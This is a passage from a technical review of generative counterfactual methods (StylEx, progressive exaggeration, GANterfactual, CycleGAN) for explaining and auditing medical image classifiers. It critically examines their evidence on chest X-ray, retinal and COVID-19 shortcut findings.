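The preprint contradicts itself about the direction of the exposure finding, and the journal version does not correct this. The journal's summary links "underexposure" to a prediction of abnormality, and its discussion refers to "low exposure", but its results section reports "over-exposure (i.e., darker images)". Darker is probably correct, because the panel's notes in the supplement, which record what the experts saw, also describe darker images. The confusion may come from photography, where underexposure makes a picture dark,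 whereas an X-ray film darkens as more radiation reaches it.

The panel's main explanation was the patient's position. Hospitals usually use a portable machine at the bedside to X-ray patients who are too ill to stand, and the beam passes from front to back. Patients who can stand are usually X-rayed in a radiology room, with the beam passing from back to front. Bedside images vary more in exposure and come from sicker people, so darkness could predict abnormality without being a sign of disease. To prevent this, Lang and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier for each position.

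Exposure may also indicate where an image came from. The training data combined X-rays from five Indian hospital centres with an American collection that contained an unusually high share of abnormal cases. If the American images were also darker, the classifier could use darkness to tell the collections apart. The panel asked whether exposure varied between clinical sites and regions.

Position also affected the classifier that predicts race. Higher collarbones lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black. Collarbones tend to appear higher in bedside X-rays, and Lang and colleagues note that the direction of the effect matches the dataset, where bedside images made up 69% of the X-rays of Black patients and 76% of those of white patients. The panel had expected the opposite effect because Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalisation rates.

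The difference could explain why collarbone position matters, but it could account for very little of the classifier's accuracy. Based on the supplement's image counts for each position and racial group, a classifier that used only the position would have an AUC of about 0.53. Guessing gives 0.5, and the real classifier reached 0.96.

The panel also called lung size a likely confounder. Larger upper lungs, which made the classifier less likely to predict that a patient was Black, can be a sign of chronic lung disease. Some studies report that this disease is less common among Black people, but others report that Black patients are screened for it less often.

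The last of these cases concerns the corneal arcus, a pale ring at the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age. At first, the medical experts did not know which way this attribute affected the prediction. They expected a thicker ring to raise predicted HbA1c, because older patients tend to have poorer control of their diabetes, but it lowered the prediction. The experts then proposed that the screening programme refers its sickest patients elsewhere, and that the older patients who remain are therefore healthier than average. The researchers checked this explanation against plots of HbA1c and eye disease by age.

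In this case, the experts had a sensible medical explanation for an effect that did not exist. The collarbone prediction failed in the same way. An explanation that fits an attribute is therefore weak evidence until someone tests it against data, as the researchers did in both cases.

### Associations without an explanation

A paler eyelid margin raised predicted HbA1c. The panel suggested that the cause was a disease of the meibomian glands, which line the eyelids and secrete oil. Studies have found this disease more often in people with diabetes. But every patient in the eye dataset had diabetes, so the disease could explain the result only if it were more common or more severe at higher blood sugar. Medicines, irritants, make-up and hygiene are other possible causes, and Lang and colleagues advise against using eyelid colour alone for screening.

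In the retinal photographs, more visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, made the classifier more likely to predict that a person was male. Earlier research had suggested the reverse. The panel thought that the men and women in the dataset might differ in short-sightedness or pigmentation. If so, this sex difference would be specific to the dataset, whereas the journal's summary presents sex differences in the retina as previously unknown and physiologically plausible.

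More conspicuous bones made the classifier more likely to predict that a patient was Black. These bones may be denser, and studies have reported differences in average bone density between racial groups, but the panel declined to attribute the effect to biology. Race is a social category, and the dataset had no measurements of nutrition or environmental exposures, which also affect bone.

### What the panel could not settle

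StylEx edits an attribute in an image and measures the classifier's response, which gives direct evidence of whether the attribute affects the output, although the edit may change something else as well. This is no evidence that the attribute has any causal connection with the patient's condition, because the classifier learned only which features and labels occur together. Wevolver quotes a warning from Lang and Inbar Mosseri, a co-inventor of StylEx: "Our method explains a classifier, not reality."

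Lang and colleagues report that the animations made subtle changes visible, but that in some cases the experts still could not describe or explain them. These cases are as important as the others for anyone studying the classifier, because an attribute has the same effect on the score whether or not a doctor can name it.

The selection of attributes may also make the findings look more medically sensible than they are, because attributes that seemed physiologically implausible were less likely to reach the panel. Known signs make up 7 of the 15 attributes the panel reviewed, but their share of all 42 could be much lower.

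### What the positive controls prove

The generator drew cataract spokes, which are a real sign, the search found them, and an ophthalmologist recognised them, so StylEx can detect a cue. But this doesn't show how often StylEx produces an attribute that the classifier ignores, or one whose visible change isn't what affects the score. Estimating that would require negative controls, such as showing the panel animations of coordinates with no effect on the prediction. If the experts explained those just as readily, their other explanations would be less trustworthy.

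The controls also come from different tasks from the three unexplained attributes. The panel found known signs for cataract, haemoglobin, smoking, blood pressure and abnormal X-rays, but none for HbA1c, sex or race, whose classifiers produced the unexplained attributes. Doctors are not trained to make these three predictions from such images, so it is unsurprising that the panel found no known signs. But StylEx trains a new generator for each classifier, so success with cataracts is weak evidence that the HbA1c generator draws its cues correctly.

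The generator may add a sign that looks correct but that the classifier ignores. Radiologists expect an enlarged heart in an abnormal X-ray, so they have less reason to question it than they would eyeliner in an eye photograph. A test on real photographs would be the strongest evidence for the eyelid finding.

### A faster search for chest X-rays

Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022), in *CheXplaining in Style*, had already applied a version of StylEx to CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. For each of three conditions (enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, and collapsed lung tissue), they trained a generator and a classifier that separated X-rays with the condition from healthy ones. The generator was a conditional StyleGAN2, so both it and the discriminator received a class label, which here was the classifier's prediction for the original image.

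AttFind took 12 hours to search the 3,040 style coordinates of this generator. Atad and colleagues therefore developed EigenFind, which tests a few combined directions instead of single coordinates:

1. Factorise StyleSpace, as Shen and Zhou did, and keep the first eight eigenvectors.
2. Move each image along each eigenvector and average the change in the classifier's logit.
3. Try the directions on each image in order of average effect until one flips the prediction.

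The search took five minutes, and on 600 images per condition it flipped almost as many predictions.

| Condition | AttFind flip rate | EigenFind flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue | 94% | 94% |
| Enlarged heart | 96% | 95% |
| Fluid around the lung | 94% | 91% |

StylEx was designed to show one attribute at a time, but EigenFind partly loses this separation because an eigenvector can change many style coordinates at once. Radiologists listed the main features of each disease, then looked for them in ten healthy X-rays altered along each of the three most significant directions. They found most of the main features, but some directions produced several together, so a flip in the classification along those directions doesn't show which feature caused it.

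The direction numbers also conflict with the description of the search, which supposedly used only the first eight directions. For each disease, two of the three directions shown to the radiologists are numbered between 12 and 18. If the directions are numbered by eigenvalue size, a search of the first eight would have missed most of the directions that mattered. Discarding a small PCA component carries the same risk, since it can have a large effect on the classifier.

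In one altered X-ray, a pacemaker appeared as the prediction changed from healthy to enlarged heart. Atad and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to associate pacemakers with heart disease. That is plausible, but the generator's training data also contained pacemakers and enlarged hearts together, so it could have added the device even if pacemakers had no effect on the classifier's prediction. Adding a pacemaker without changing the heart's size would be a better test.

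### Later work

Later papers have tended to treat StylEx as a method to improve on. *ProjectedEx* (2025), which concerns prostate cancer in MRI scans, criticises StylEx's images as not realistic or clinically relevant enough, partly because the features are so subtle. Lang and colleagues had warned that StyleGAN works better on standardised images than on varied ones, such as photographs of skin conditions. Training StylEx also took a lot of computation, running for eight days on four of Google's specialised AI chips.

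He and Gori's 2026 method also uses StyleGAN but generates images without the classifier. It transfers each edit from the latent vector to the generator's intermediate feature maps to preserve fine detail.

*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) argues that StylEx finds only a limited range of attributes and may miss others that affect the score. Its alternative, DiffEx, uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to propose attributes for a subject. It also replaces the GAN with a text-to-image diffusion model, so the user does not have to train a new generator. In the 2025 conference version, Kazimi reports richer explanations for faces, retinas and plant diseases. But because DiffEx starts from a list of named attributes, it would find the pale eyelid margin only if the vision-language model had proposed it.

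## Image translators trained against the classifier

StylEx trains a generator with the classifier and then searches the generator for single attributes. An image translator instead converts a whole image of one class into a version in another class. If its training loss includes the classifier under study, its output is the counterfactual image, and no search is needed.

### Requesting a score

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) gave the translator a second input, the change δ the user wants in the classifier's output. If an X-ray scores 0.2 for an enlarged heart, the user sets δ = 0.5 to request a version of it that scores 0.7.

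An encoder E turns the image x into a latent vector. The method divides the outputs from 0 to 1 into equal bins, and the generator G receives the latent vector together with the number c of the bin that contains f(x) + δ. The counterfactual image is

x_δ = G(E(x), c)

Training combines three kinds of loss:

- **Realism.** A discriminator compares generated images with real ones. It also receives the bin number, so it learns what real images in each bin look like.
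- **Agreement with the classifier.** As in StylEx, a Kullback–Leibler divergence sends a gradient back through the fixed classifier. Here it compares the altered image's score with the requested one, not with the original's.
- **Self-consistency.** With c₀ as the original image's bin, the loss adds ‖x − G(E(x), c₀)‖₁ and ‖x − G(E(x_δ), c₀)‖₁. The first term penalises changes that nobody requested. The second penalises a translator that cannot get back to the original from the altered image.

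To make a graded sequence, the user encodes the image once and runs the generator for each bin. Ten bins give ten images, whose scores should rise from about 0.05 to 0.95. The discriminator's test for bin k sums k − 1 learned terms, so the tests for neighbouring bins differ by one term. This encourages gradual changes from one image to the next.

Singla and colleagues tested the method on celebrity faces and chest X-rays at 128 by 128 pixels. The classifier's actual output followed the requested one almost perfectly for age, and less closely for smiling and enlarged hearts. The images were far more realistic than those xGEMs produced with a VAE, with an FID of 36 against 106 for smiles and 58 against 326 for X-rays.

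The translator often changed more than it should have. A face-recognition network matched the altered face to the original in 85% of the smile edits but only 72% of the age edits. On X-rays, the generator kept the shape and size of the lungs but had trouble with breast tissue and collarbones. A viewer could easily mistake a shifted collarbone for a feature the classifier uses, especially since Lang and colleagues found a classifier that does respond to collarbone height.

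Singla and colleagues also retrained the age translator with one loss removed at a time.

| Loss removed | FID | Faces matched to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 72% |
| Realism | 67.2 | 99.8% |
| Agreement with the classifier | 44.9 | 99.4% |
| Self-consistency | 72.2 | 0% |

Without the classifier loss, the images became more realistic and almost all kept the person's identity, probably because training put less pressure on the translator to alter the face. However, small differences between such runs mean little, because the match rate varies widely with the strength of the classifier loss. Making the loss ten times as strong raised the match rate from 72% to 97%, and making it a hundred times as strong lowered it to 42%.

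### A planted bias that barely showed

Like Joshi and colleagues, Singla and colleagues deliberately biased a classifier to see whether the method would reveal the bias. They trained one smile classifier on photographs in which everyone who smiled was male, and another on a balanced set. A separate classifier then judged the gender of the altered faces.

When Singla and colleagues requested a face without a smile, the apparent gender changed in 35% of the images for the biased classifier and 8% for the other. When they requested a smile, the figures were 12% and 7%. Each classifier had its own translator, so some of the difference could come from the translators. They warn that a GAN reproduces any bias in its training data, so the comparison is fair only if both translators learned from the same photographs.

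Crowd workers then viewed the sequences and chose whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing. For the biased classifier, they chose "smile and gender" 12.5% of the time. The paper nevertheless reports 93.75% accuracy for bias detection because it counts "smile" as the correct answer for both classifiers, so workers who missed the bias were scored as correct.

The gender change was easier to see when the two classifiers' sequences were shown side by side, but someone auditing a real classifier rarely has an unbiased one to compare it with. Singla and colleagues note that the workers detected the bias about as often as the gender classifier did. This suggests that the workers missed little and that the images showed the bias only weakly.

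### Keeping pacemakers in the picture

In *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to a classifier of 14 chest X-ray findings. They trained separate translators for enlarged heart, pleural effusion and oedema (fluid in the lungs), using ten bins and 256 by 256 pixel images.

Because an ordinary pixel loss gives small structures little weight, the X-ray version replaces it with

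L_rec(x, x′) = Σⱼ [ Σ Sⱼ(x) |x − x′| / Σ Sⱼ(x) ] + D_KL[O(x) ‖ O(x′)]

Sⱼ(x) marks the pixels that belong to region j, such as the heart or the lungs, and the inner sums run over pixels. Dividing by the region's size makes the penalty for an average error of 0.1 the same in a region of 5,000 pixels as in one of 50,000. O(x) contains an object detector's probabilities that devices such as pacemakers are present.

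The researchers ran the detector on counterfactual versions of X-rays in which it had found a pacemaker. It found the pacemaker again in 52% of them with the researchers' loss and 40% with the ordinary pixel loss. For other hardware, the rates were 63% and 32%. The detector was only 80% accurate, so some of the missing devices may be its errors. The researchers' loss also applies only when the translator redraws the original, either directly or by translating the counterfactual back, and not to the counterfactual itself.

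Singla and colleagues treat a vanished pacemaker as a defect because a reader might think the image shows another patient. They also report that pacemakers had little effect on the classifier in a separate test. But if a classifier relies on chest tubes, a translator that always preserves them would hide that reliance from an auditor. The user therefore has to check whether devices affect the score before training a translator to preserve them.

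### Measuring hearts and lung corners

The researchers measured two diagnostic signs to test whether the changes made medical sense. The first was the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the heart's width divided by the chest's width. A ratio above 0.5 indicates an enlarged heart. For effusion, a detector scored how healthy the angle between the diaphragm and the chest wall looked, since fluid blunts this normally sharp angle.

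They selected X-rays that scored below 0.2 or above 0.8 and requested the opposite extreme. The cardiothoracic ratio rose when they requested an enlarged heart and fell when they requested a normal one. The corner score also changed in the expected direction for effusion. All these differences were statistically significant (p of about 0.0001 or less).

Singla and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on clinically relevant features. The measurements show only that the translator draws a larger heart when the user requests a higher score, and two of its losses could cause that. The classifier loss would enlarge the heart if the classifier responds to heart size. The discriminator loss could enlarge it even if the classifier ignores heart size, because the discriminator has learned what real X-rays in the highest bin look like, and most of them may show large hearts.

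In the earlier example of an X-ray with three numbers, the classifier uses exposure and the chest tube but not heart width. Because exposure and heart width rise together in the data, films with high scores still tend to show wide hearts. A film with high exposure and a narrow heart would look unusual for its bin, so the discriminator would penalise it, and the translator would learn to widen the heart.

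### Twelve residents and six X-rays

In a reader study, 12 radiology residents looked at six X-rays and the classifier's decision on whether each showed an enlarged heart. They saw each decision with no explanation, with a heatmap, with a two-image loop from CycleGAN (a translator trained without the classifier), and with the graded sequence. They rated how much they agreed with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

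| Statement | No explanation | Heatmap | CycleGAN | Graded sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how the system made its assessment | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| The changes relate to an enlarged heart | – | – | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| The images look like chest X-rays | – | – | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| The images look like the same patient | – | – | 4.51 | 4.14 |

For understanding, the only significant difference was between the graded sequence and no explanation (p = 0.018), so the study doesn't establish that the sequence is better than a heatmap. The ratings also measure how well people think they understand. Even with no explanation, people linked understanding to the decision being correct, or assumed that the system reasons as a radiologist does, in 23 of the 72 responses.

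The residents also chose the most helpful explanation for each X-ray. According to the paper's text, 57% of the responses favoured the graded sequence, but the results table gives 24%, and the four shares in the table add up to only 63%. The graded sequence comes first in both, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Some residents noticed changes in density or contrast unrelated to heart size. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned these as shortcuts. However, residents made such comments in 17 responses each for the graded sequence and for CycleGAN, which had no access to the classifier. The changes could instead reflect how X-rays with and without enlarged hearts differ in the dataset.

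### Adding a classifier to CycleGAN

CycleGAN is also the starting point for Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*. It consists of two translators that learn from two sets of images, without needing matched pairs of the same patient. Let X be the normal chest X-rays and Y those with pneumonia. Generator G turns a normal X-ray x into one with pneumonia, and generator F turns a pneumonia X-ray y into a normal one. Each has a discriminator. The one for G, called D_Y, gives the adversarial loss

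L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E[log D_Y(y)] + E[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))]

and D_X does the same for F. On its own, this loss would let G return a convincing pneumonia X-ray of a different patient. The cycle loss discourages this by translating each image there and back:

L_cycle = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

An identity loss penalises changes to images that already belong to the target class:

L_identity = E‖G(y) − y‖₁ + E‖F(x) − x‖₁

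None of these terms involves the classifier. As Mertes and colleagues point out, a classifier makes mistakes and may ignore some of the features that distinguish the classes, so a plain CycleGAN can't be said to explain its decisions. They therefore added a fourth term. If C(x) = (p_X, p_Y) gives the classifier's probabilities for the two classes, it is

L_counter = E‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖² + E‖C(F(y)) − (1, 0)‖²

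The full loss adds both adversarial losses, 10 times the cycle loss, the identity loss and the new term.

With the target (0, 1), the penalty reaches zero only when the classifier is completely certain. If the classifier gives a translated image probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, it already predicts pneumonia, but the penalty is still 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Training therefore favours more clouding in the lungs than is needed to change the prediction, which conflicts with the aim of changing the image as little as possible. Mertes and colleagues chose this target because laypeople need obvious differences. They suggest (0.49, 0.51) for subtler changes, which might suit experts better, but did not test it thoroughly.

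The pneumonia classifier had an accuracy of 91.7% on a dataset of 14,863 X-rays. When the translator was trained with the classifier term in its loss, 94.7% of the translated test images changed the classifier's prediction, compared with 37.8% for a plain CycleGAN.

### Laypeople predict the classifier

Mertes and colleagues then recruited 118 people online, only eight of whom reported healthcare experience. Each person saw one kind of explanation: counterfactual images, LIME or LRP. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one image and highlights the most important patches. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) traces the classifier's score back through the network and gives each pixel a share of it.

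The participants predicted the classifier's decision on 12 X-rays, half of which it had classified wrongly. They could move a slider to blend the original X-ray into its explanation. The table gives the advantage of counterfactual images as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations.

| Measure | Against LIME | Against LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's decision | 1.55 | 1.47 |
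| Describing what the classifier looks for | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Confidence in detecting pneumonia in future | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Trust in the system | not significant | 0.58 |
| Less anger | not significant | 0.83 |
| More relaxation | not significant | 0.96 |

The abstract of *GANterfactual* claims better trust and emotions than with either heatmap method, but the results support this only for LRP.

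The largest effect was on prediction, but participants could work out the classifier's decision from the direction of the change, without learning which features it uses. A successful counterfactual image belongs to the class that the classifier did not assign to the original. If the lungs become cloudier as the slider moves, the classifier must have classified the original as healthy.

The written descriptions are better evidence because participants had to name the cue themselves. The scorers gave full credit for mentioning opacity, since the dataset defines its pneumonia class by opacity in the lungs. A description that earned full credit doesn't prove that the classifier relies on opacity, because a classifier that used some other difference between the two sets of X-rays could have led to the same images and descriptions.

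Researchers still use and develop such GAN methods. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (September 2026) uses GANterfactual as its GAN baseline alongside MoPaDi, a diffusion method. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) proposes another GAN for counterfactual medical images.

### One pass per image, one translator per classifier

Once trained, a translator produces each counterfactual image in one forward pass, without the search that Latent Shift and xGEMs run for every image. Most of the computation happens in training, which has to start again for each new classifier, as it does with StylEx.

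One classifier may need several translators. Singla and colleagues trained one for each of three findings. GANterfactual needs one CycleGAN for every pair of classes, or k(k − 1)/2 for k classes, so it would need 19,900 for the 200 bird species that StylEx handled with one generator.

A translator also has no separate control for each attribute. In a graded sequence of chest X-rays, the heart may widen while the image darkens and the collarbones shift. The user can't change just one of these to see its effect, which StylEx is meant to allow.

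In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues relied on dermatologists to interpret such combined changes. They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from lesions that resemble it, using ordinary clinical photographs and images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier for skin. A generative model produced the counterfactual images, and the dermatologists translated the differences into medical features. According to the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), an announcement from the lead author's university, the goal was to learn where the classifiers do and do not use clinically significant features.

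### Why a high flip rate is weak evidence

The classifier loss penalises the translator whenever the classifier does not assign the intended class to the altered image. A high flip rate on new images is therefore mainly evidence that training succeeded, and only weak evidence that the visible changes are the ones that affect the classifier's output.

Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies only on a small hospital marker in the corner of the X-ray, and the marker is more common on pneumonia X-rays. The classifier loss trains the translator to add the marker, while the discriminator trains it to add clouding, because real pneumonia X-rays are cloudy. The altered images flip the prediction every time, and most viewers would conclude that the classifier responds to clouding. The flip rate doesn't expose this mistake, because it would be just as high if the classifier did respond to clouding. It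 would also be high if the translator flipped the prediction with a pattern too faint to see.

Singla and colleagues' comparison shows how closely this measure follows the training objective. They counted the share of images whose score changed by more than 0.8, which is a stricter test than whether the predicted class flipped.

| Finding | Graded translator | xGEMs | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
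| Enlarged heart | 91% | 91% | 43% |
| Pleural effusion | 97% | 97% | 49% |
| Oedema | 98% | 66% | 57% |

For the first two findings, xGEMs has the same flip rate as the translator, although its FID is two to three times as high. Both methods optimise the classifier's output directly. CycleGAN has the most realistic images and the lowest flip rates, as expected without a classifier term. Its failures matter because an image that leaves the prediction unchanged is not a counterfactual. But the higher flip rates of the other two methods don't show that their explanations are more faithful. Mertes and colleagues state that their own flip rates do not measure the quality of the explanations.

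A low rate can be more informative than a high one, because the translator failed at something it was trained to do. GANterfactual flipped the classifier's prediction for 99.8% of the normal X-rays but only 87.2% of those with pneumonia. A plain CycleGAN flipped 34.6% and 42.4%, respectively. The classifier term thus helped more when the translator had to add signs of disease, perhaps because adding something that the classifier treats as pneumonia is easier than removing every such sign.

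## Image translators trained on labels alone

A plain CycleGAN trains without a classifier, so it turns a normal X-ray into the same pneumonia X-ray no matter which classifier a researcher wants to explain. The changes show how the two labelled sets of training images differ. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) distinguishes counterfactual explanations of a given classifier from "what-if" images that a generator produces without one.

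Researchers still use image translators trained on labels alone to audit classifiers, because a classifier trained on the same two sets of images could have learned any difference between them, though the translator alone can't show whether the classifier did.

### From a dataset difference to a cue

One necessary test is to run the classifier on the translated images. If its output hardly changes, the differences in the pictures don't explain its decisions. This kind of training doesn't reward changing the classifier's prediction, so a changed prediction is better evidence here than it is for a translator trained to change the classifier's predictions. The plain CycleGAN that Mertes and colleagues tested left most predictions unchanged.

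The other test changes one cue at a time. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of cues, with weight wᵢ for cue i, and translation changes cue i by dᵢ. The score then changes by

Δs = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

The pictures show the changes dᵢ, which come from the datasets. The weights wᵢ belong to the classifier, and its output on a translated image reveals only the weighted sum of the changes. Suppose translation adds a hospital marker and clouds the lungs, and each change has size 1. Classifier A gives the marker a weight of 8 and the clouding a weight of 0, while classifier B has these weights reversed. The same translated X-ray raises both scores from −4 to 4 and flips both predictions. Adding only the marker raises A's score by 8 and leaves B's unchanged.

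*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) trains a CycleGAN for each pair of classes and uses the classifier to filter the translated images, discarding any that score below 0.8 for the target class. The method assumes that most of the remaining differences are relevant to the decision. But an image can pass this filter because of a single cue, whatever else the translator changed.

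### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) carried out both tests on chest X-ray classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Many earlier projects had taken X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and those of patients without it from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label. In an announcement from the researchers' department, the Allen School (2021), Janizek warned that such data let a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

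The researchers built two datasets. They followed the usual practice for Dataset I and took both groups in Dataset II from the same Spanish region. The last column shows the share of X-rays taken with the beam passing from front to back. These shares come from DeGrave's thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), which describes the study more fully.

| Dataset | Collection | Role | X-rays | Origin | Front to back |
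|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | GitHub-COVID | COVID-19 | 408 | Journal figures and websites | 26% |
| I | ChestX-ray14 | No COVID-19 | 112,120 | One hospital in the United States | 40% |
| II | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | COVID-19 | 1,596 | Several hospitals around Valencia | 58% |
| II | PadChest | No COVID-19 | 96,270 | One hospital in Valencia | 5% |

Classifiers trained on Dataset I had an average AUC of 0.99 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on Dataset II. Those trained on Dataset II had an average of 0.995 on new images from their own sources but 0.70 on Dataset I, although the researchers had expected Dataset II to contain fewer shortcuts. In each case, the classifiers lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

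Nine other network architectures also did much worse on outside images. The drop persisted when the researchers counted an X-ray in the Spanish COVID-19 collection as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it, so different definitions of COVID-19 in the two datasets are unlikely to explain it. The remaining explanation is that the classifiers used cues specific to the sources, but a fall in AUC doesn't show which ones.

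### What the CycleGAN changed

To find candidates, the researchers trained a CycleGAN on each dataset, which took about a week per network on one graphics processor. The networks made both lungs more opaque when adding COVID-19 to an image and clearer when removing it, which matches what radiologists look for. But they also frequently added or removed annotations and laterality markers (letters that identify the left or right side of the body), and they changed the opacity of the image borders, which varies with the patient's position and the direction of the beam.

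The classifiers reliably assigned the translated X-rays to the new class. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that the CycleGAN had altered most of the features their classifiers used. The thesis calls the altered features "approximately a superset" of those features.

The flips don't support such a strong conclusion, because a flip shows only that the altered features outweighed the rest. Suppose classifier A also gives the sharpness of the film a weight of 3, and the translator doesn't change sharpness. The score still rises from −4 to 4, and the result gives no sign that sharpness matters.

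According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of classifiers to reflect the variation that can arise in training. A CycleGAN trained on one dataset produces the same images for all of these classifiers.

### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

The stronger evidence comes from edits to single features of real X-rays. The researchers swapped the laterality markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. In another X-ray without COVID-19, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the COVID-19 images. The classifier's output is in log odds (logits).

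| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker from the COVID-19 image placed on the negative image | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Marker from the negative image placed on the COVID-19 image | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners of a negative image | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

As a control, the researchers made 1,000 swaps or moves of random patches of the same size for each edit. This accounts for the visible seam that pasting a patch can leave, which might itself affect the classifier. No random patch lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did. By the researchers' formula for p-values, only four of the 1,000 raised the negative image's score more than the marker did, and four raised it more than the shoulders did.

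The marker and the shoulders therefore affect this classifier, but none of the three edits moves the probability across 50%. The marker changed the log odds by 13.85 for the negative image but only 5.63 for the positive one, so its effect depends on the rest of the image. These numbers come from individual X-rays, but DeGrave reports that repeating the edits on a random sample confirmed that the classifiers use both shortcuts.

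Heatmaps had also highlighted the markers, and the idea of moving the shoulders came from the heatmaps, so the CycleGAN contributed less to the swaps than it may seem. The CycleGAN shows that lung opacity differs between the sets, and heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs. But the edits didn't test opacity separately, so how much it contributed to the scores is unknown.

### When several shortcuts carry the same information

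The researchers cropped each X-ray to its central 75% to remove the markers and retrained the classifiers, but performance on outside images didn't improve, so the markers were probably not the main problem. They suggest that the datasets contain many redundant shortcuts, so a classifier deprived of one can learn another. Possible shortcuts include the size of the lungs in the frame, the shadows of the shoulder blades and the texture of the image. A list of dataset differences is therefore useful even if it includes cues that the current classifier ignores, because the next one might use them.

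Some shortcuts may even work on images from an outside hospital. Men made up a larger share of the COVID-19 cases in both datasets, and retrained versions of the network could predict a patient's sex from outside images with an AUC of at least 0.94. DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible but less certain than the marker result, because the COVID-19 classifier may not use sex even though sex correlates with the label and a network can be trained to predict it.

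The thesis gives firmer evidence from a third dataset, in which the sources differed less because X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and the same period. Although it had about a twentieth as many images as Dataset II, classifiers trained on it transferred better, reaching an AUC of 0.80 on Dataset I, compared with 0.70 for those trained on Dataset II (p = 0.016).

Later work has tested datasets for one named difference at a time. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each designed to detect one shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the X-rays with and without COVID-19, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks could do this on COVIDx, an early public collection, but not on three collections curated by medical professionals. This method identifies the cue more clearly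 than a CycleGAN's picture does, but it too describes the data and not any particular COVID-19 classifier.

### Brightness at the centre of the retina

In *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) used a translator to look for an unknown sign of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, rather than for a shortcut. The most accurate diagnosis uses a three-dimensional scan, but screening programmes usually rely on flat photographs. Doctors check these for hard exudates, yellow deposits that often accompany the swelling.

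A network trained on photographs had an AUC of 0.74 when its labels came from doctors who had seen only the photographs. The same kind of network reached 0.85 when the labels came from the scans, so the photographs evidently contained a sign that doctors were not using.

Before training the translator, the researchers narrowed down where this sign was. They cropped the images to circles of different sizes around the fovea, the centre of sharpest vision, and around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and trained a new classifier on each set of crops. Most of the information came from around the fovea. Heatmaps for the scan-label classifier also centred there, while those for the other classifier highlighted the exudates.

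The translator was a CycleGAN with a direct path from input to output, so it could easily copy pixels that didn't need to change. The researchers kept it separate from the classifier M throughout training. They argue that the translator might otherwise encode the class directly in the image, as earlier work on hidden patterns in CycleGAN images had suggested.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues then checked the translations with M by applying the translator up to four times in a row and calculating M's AUC with the original labels. If every image took on the appearance of the other class, M would rank the pairs in reverse, and its AUC would fall from 0.85 to about 0.15. The AUC did fall with repeated translation on about 200 photographs, although they describe the translator as fooling M only "to an extent".

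Repetition also made the changes large enough for people to see. Adding the disease created exudates and gradually brightened the fovea, and removing it did the reverse. The exudates were expected. The brightening was too slight to see until after several passes.

To test the two signs separately, the researchers measured the average red, green and blue intensity in ten concentric circles around the fovea. They trained simple classifiers on these 30 numbers, on the presence of exudates, and on both together.

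| Information available | Linear classifier, AUC | Small neural network, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Colours around the fovea | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Presence of exudates | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Whole photograph (M) | – | 0.85 |

Adding the colours to the exudates raises the AUC by about 0.08, so the colours clearly add information. The two signs together perform nearly as well as M, although a version of M also trained to predict other patient data reached an AUC of 0.89. Exudates are yellow and may affect the average colours, so the colour measurements don't isolate brightening from everything else near the fovea.

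This experiment shows that the signs predict the disease, which is what a doctor looking for a new sign wants to know. But it doesn't show that M uses them, because two classifiers can have similar AUCs and depend on different features. DeGrave makes the same criticism of a later study that used hand-made measurements to predict sex from retinal photographs. M's response to the translated images is some evidence that it uses the signs, but exudates and brightness changed together in those images. A direct test would brighten only the fovea of a real photograph and run M on the result.

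Narayanaswamy and colleagues suggest that swelling flattens the natural dip at the fovea and so changes how it reflects light. They write in their abstract that the framework explains the underlying mechanism, but in their supplement they write that this interpretation needs more extensive validation with paired scans and photographs.

### Leaving out the classifier on purpose

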